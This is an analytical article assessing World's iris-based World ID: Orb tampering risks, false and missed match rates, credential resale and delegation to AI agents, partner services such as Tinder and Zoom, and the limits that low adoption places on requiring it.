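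Orb operators have more chances to cheat than the people they scan. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators in several regions had been reprimanded for trying to fake scans and for stealing tokens from the people they scanned. It doesn't say whether any fake scan succeeded.

A compromised Orb could do more damage. A secure chip in each device signs the iris codes, as Biometric Update explained in 2023, so the rest of the system can check that a code came from a real Orb. An attacker who extracted the signing key could presumably submit invented codes, which would pass the duplicate check because they would match nobody in the database. *The Orb's Eye*, a paper from INSS at the US National Defense University, treats infiltration of Orb hardware by states and other groups as a possible threat.

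### Whether anyone can enrol twice

An iris code has more than 10,000 bits, and World compares two codes by the share of bits that differ. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another part of the white paper, codes from different eyes differ in about 45 percent of their bits once the software has tried several rotations. Two images of the same eye generally differ in less than 30 percent. World sets a threshold between these two levels and treats any pair of codes below it as a match.

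Even a tiny error rate matters when World compares each newcomer with millions of enrolled people. Suppose each comparison wrongly produces a match with probability *f*, and *N* people have already enrolled. The chance that World wrongly turns away an honest newcomer is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is about *N* × *f* while that product is small. If *f* were one in a trillion, the chance would be about 0.002 percent with 18 million people enrolled and 0.8 percent with 8 billion. The total number of people wrongly turned away is roughly *N*² × *f* / 2, so it grows with the square of enrolment. At the same error rate, the total would be about 160 by the time World reached 18 million people and 32 million by the time it reached 8 billion.

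World's published false match rate is lower than this, at one in 40 trillion comparisons. At that rate, a new user today would have about a one in 2.2 million chance of being falsely matched to someone already enrolled, rising to one in 5,000 with 8 billion people enrolled.

World seems to have calculated that rate rather than observed it. The white paper puts the chance that two different eyes fall below a threshold of 38 percent at 1.6 in 10 million. Squaring that gives about one in 39 trillion, the chance that both eyes match by accident if the two matches are independent. World's test used 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and produced no errors. At best, that rules out error rates above roughly one in 800,000, and only if the pairs were independent, which they can't have been with so few people. At one in 800,000, though, a newcomer today would face more than 20 false matches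 and almost nobody could enrol. World's growth to 18 million therefore shows that the true rate is far lower, but doesn't establish how much lower.

The evidence for iris recognition in general is better. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), John Daugman used 632,500 images from a border-control programme in the Middle East and found a false match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. He was testing his own algorithm, but World's iris code descends from his method.

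The opposite error, a missed match, lets a cheat sign up twice. This risk doesn't grow with the database, because a returning cheat only has to avoid matching their own earlier iris code. World concluded that it could reach billions of people only by requiring both eyes to match before turning someone away, since otherwise it would reject too many honest newcomers. But under this rule, one badly captured eye is enough to hide a duplicate. The white paper cites three iris systems that miss 0.014, 0.5 and 4.5 percent of true matches with a single eye. If the eyes fail independently, requiring both to match roughly doubles those rates, to 0.03, 1 and 9 percent.

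*Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame, is the closest thing to an outside test. It tested World's open-source iris software on eight public collections of images, none taken with an Orb. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000, the software missed between 0 and about 5 percent of true matches, depending on the collection, among the images of living people that it accepted. In 2018 tests by the US standards agency NIST, the best one-to-one matcher missed about 0.6 percent at a stricter setting of one false match in 100,000.

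World's software also failed to process 2 percent of the images in the easiest collection, 67 percent in the hardest collection from living people, and 86 percent of photographs of dead people's eyes. Khan and colleagues count this against the software, which is reasonable for a general-purpose tool. But an Orb can take another picture, so rejecting a poor one mostly just takes extra time. The larger limitation is that a test at one in 10,000 can't confirm a claimed rate of one in 40 trillion, and a stricter threshold would miss more duplicates.

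None of these tests involved people trying to beat the system. Forrester notes that alcohol can dilate the pupil and cause an iris scanner to reject the right person. On a phone, that would lock out the owner, but at an Orb it could let someone who already has a World ID get a second one. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) measured deliberate evasion with a face database and found that people who changed their appearance escaped detection in 1.8 percent of attempts. Irises are harder to disguise than faces, so the figure is weak evidence about the Orb, but World could run the same kind of test.

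Wang and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur regardless of image quality. If one person has two enrolments in progress at once, the system may compare both with a database that contains neither, and correctly find no match for either. They couldn't establish from World's published protocol whether the system checks again before issuing the credential. They compared designs and didn't audit the live network, which may well have such a check.

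Missed duplicates would be a small problem even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If a tenth of World's 18 million verified humans had tried to get a second ID and 1 percent of those had succeeded, there would be 18,000 duplicates, or 0.1 percent of the total.

### Whether the credential stays with its owner

An attacker who wants many World IDs can buy or rent them from people who enrolled honestly, which is easier than fooling an Orb many times. Press reports since 2023 have described brokers offering verified accounts for sale, and Singapore's police have investigated people suspected of trading in them. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many accounts have been sold. Many people enrolled for the tokens and had little other use for the credential, so they had little to lose by selling it.

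In an essay published when World's token launched in July 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warned that people might sell or rent out their IDs, or enrol under pressure with a key that somebody else controlled. An iris scan can't prevent any of this, because the person at the Orb is a real human who hasn't enrolled before. Mukherjee and Schmitt (2023) observe that most services have no direct way to check whether their users share credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) treats World ID's guarantee as valid only to the extent that people can't resell, share or automate the ID.

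World first piloted Face Auth in September 2024 to stop people from using someone else's World ID. The Orb gives each person a signed copy of their face image, which stays on their phone. When a service requires proof that the owner is present, the app takes a selfie and compares it with that image. Somebody who has bought a World ID outright should fail this check. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials*, and some suggested similar measures, such as periodic biometric checks and credentials that expire.

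Face Auth hinders selling an ID more than renting one out, because a seller who stays in touch with the buyer can take a selfie whenever the app asks. The check protects only the services that request it, and it runs on a phone that the user or an attacker controls. According to Wang and colleagues, World has drafted a version that would compare the faces inside a protected cloud server instead. That would rely less on the phone, but people would have to send their images to the server.

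A verified person can also let a bot use their own credential without selling it. A proof shows that a verified human's credential approved an action, and software can do everything after that. World now supports this openly. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the company's AgentKit tools let people delegate their proofs to an AI agent, which can present them to other platforms. In 2025, Adrian Ludwig, the company's security chief, told Freethink that such delegation didn't yet exist.

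With delegation allowed, World ID still limits how many accounts one person can run on a service, but it no longer ensures that a human is operating them. The limit is still useful. If verified accounts sold for $30 each, an illustrative price, a thousand would cost an attacker $30,000, compared with almost nothing for ordinary accounts. That would deter a spammer who earns pennies per account, but probably not a government trying to sway an election.

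### Whether services see less abuse

World has announced many partnerships, but most of the public information about them comes from World, so confirmation from the partners matters. In spring 2026, World promoted a collaboration with Bruno Mars, but his team then said nobody had ever discussed it with them, according to Birchall (2026) in *How to save the internet*.

| Service | Status | Who has to use it | Reported effect on bots |
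|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Japan from 2025, then the US from 2026 | Optional | None |
| Zoom | Generally available since October 2026 | The company holding the call decides | None |
| Docusign | Support announced in April 2026 | No general requirement reported | None |
| Concert Kit | Used for 1,000 concert tickets | Buyers of the reserved tickets | More than 100,000 attempts reportedly blocked |
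| World Chain's reserved block space | Live since 2025 | Only users who want priority | None |

On Tinder, the check mainly addresses impersonation. Ludwig told Freethink that members could prove their photos show the same face the Orb scanned. That would help someone worried about a fake profile, but it doesn't remove profiles whose owners never take the check. Reports on the Tinder deals include no figures from Match Group, Tinder's owner, on how many members have used World ID or how many fake profiles they now encounter.

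Zoom's version is the best documented. According to sales material Torpey examined, the system compares the face image from the Orb, a fresh selfie and frames from the video call. If all of them match, a badge appears on the participant's picture. Nusca notes that companies can require the check only for sensitive calls. After a check, the badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. An intruder who took over the account during that time might inherit the badge, so the longer setting removes much of the protection. Zoom has admitted Tools for Humanity to its programme for outside software vendors, which confirms the commercial relationship but does not show how many deepfakes the product has caught.

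On Docusign, World has said that the latest version of its protocol suits large organisations because they can replace a compromised key and confirm that the same person is present throughout a session. These features are sensible for signing contracts, but there are no published fraud figures for them. In June 2026 Birchall said integrations with Shopify and Okta were still under way.

The only count of bot attempts comes from Concert Kit, World's ticketing tool. The musician Anderson .Paak reserved 1,000 tickets for verified humans and reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots. One program can make thousands of attempts, so the number of bots or touts involved is unclear. More importantly, a tout can pay verified people to buy tickets. A better measure would be the share of tickets that turned up on resale sites, compared with the share for a similar concert that used ordinary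 sales.

World Chain, the project's own blockchain, reserves part of each block for transactions from people an Orb has verified. On most blockchains, whoever pays the highest fee goes first, which favours trading bots. Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Advances Human-Centric Blockchain with New Features and Leadership* reports that the reserved space has been live since 2025. It gives verified people priority when the network is busy, but bots can still use the rest of the block. A verified person's bot can presumably use the reserved part too. The heavy traffic per address in June 2026 suggests that plenty of automated activity remained.

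The October 2026 launch for banks added little evidence. Abrams reports that the product combined the existing World ID app, Zoom check and tools for AI agents. World named no bank using it, and two of the five design partners, or their affiliates, had bought WLD.

### What 475 million proofs show

Many of the 475 million World ID proofs may have had nothing to do with keeping bots out of other companies' services. The proofs average about 26 per verified human over three years. If each fortnightly claim of WLD in World's own app counted as a proof, a person who collected every grant would have generated that many in one year. Crowdfund Insider lists fee-free transactions among the three main uses of a verified World ID, and these also take place inside World's own system.

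World's totals also differ widely. In April 2026 it reported more than 450 million proofs, but Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* quotes Tiago Sada, the product chief, as giving 150 million uses at a launch event that month. Sada may have counted only uses outside World's app, which would mean two-thirds of all proofs took place inside it, or one of the numbers may be wrong. World could resolve this by publishing the number of proofs for each service.

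Even a complete breakdown would count only successful uses. Judging whether World ID stops bots also requires knowing how many accounts failed the check and how much abuse came from accounts that passed. Revenue might be a useful substitute, because a service that keeps paying the per-verification fees Eightco describes presumably finds the checks worthwhile.

### Why few services can require it

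People verified by World make up about 0.2 percent of the global population. The 1.1 million people verified in the United States and Canada by April 2026 are roughly 0.3 percent of the population there. A general service that required an Orb scan would turn away nearly all of its customers, so most services can only make the scan optional, which gives bot operators no reason to take it.

Suppose a dating app has a million accounts, of which 100,000 are bots. If 0.3 percent of the humans have a badge, other users can be more confident that those 2,700 people are real. But among the remaining accounts, the share of bots rises only from 10 percent to 10.03 percent, so a missing badge is little reason to distrust someone. Alex Blania, World's chief executive, has made much the same point, saying that the technology matters only "if a lot of people actually use it".

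Requiring an Orb scan is more practical for a small group that somebody controls. An employer can put an Orb in the office, and a musician can set aside 1,000 tickets for people who have been scanned and sell the rest normally. Services could also accept World's selfie or document checks, which reach more people but don't provide the iris evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

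### How supporters and critics judge it

World's supporters have a good case for using the iris. The 2023 Biometric Update commentary calls it the best available biometric for billions of people and cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers the iris's false match rate very low. *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, on a cryptography blog, ranks the iris among the body's most information-rich features. Supporters can also point to a gap in existing tools. Birchall explains that a passkey can prove that someone controls a device but not that thousands of accounts have different owners.

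Critics mostly object to parts of World's system other than the iris scan. Matt Moynahan, whose company GetReal Security sells deepfake detection and so competes with World, argues that a network built to give consumers cryptocurrency is a poor foundation for corporate security, and that World verifies people only at a single point in time. World replies that its new protocol can confirm that the same person is present throughout a session. That would answer the second objection if services use the feature, but it doesn't help with people who enrolled for money and then rented out their credentials.

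INSS is concerned about a larger failure, in which falsified World IDs let "bot armies" pass as people. The danger would grow with World's success, because a fraudulent badge would be more valuable if services trusted the badge more. Jain and colleagues prefer to combine several kinds of evidence about a person, so that a service doesn't depend on any one issuer. A service could do this today by treating an Orb scan as one signal among several and continuing to monitor how verified accounts behave.
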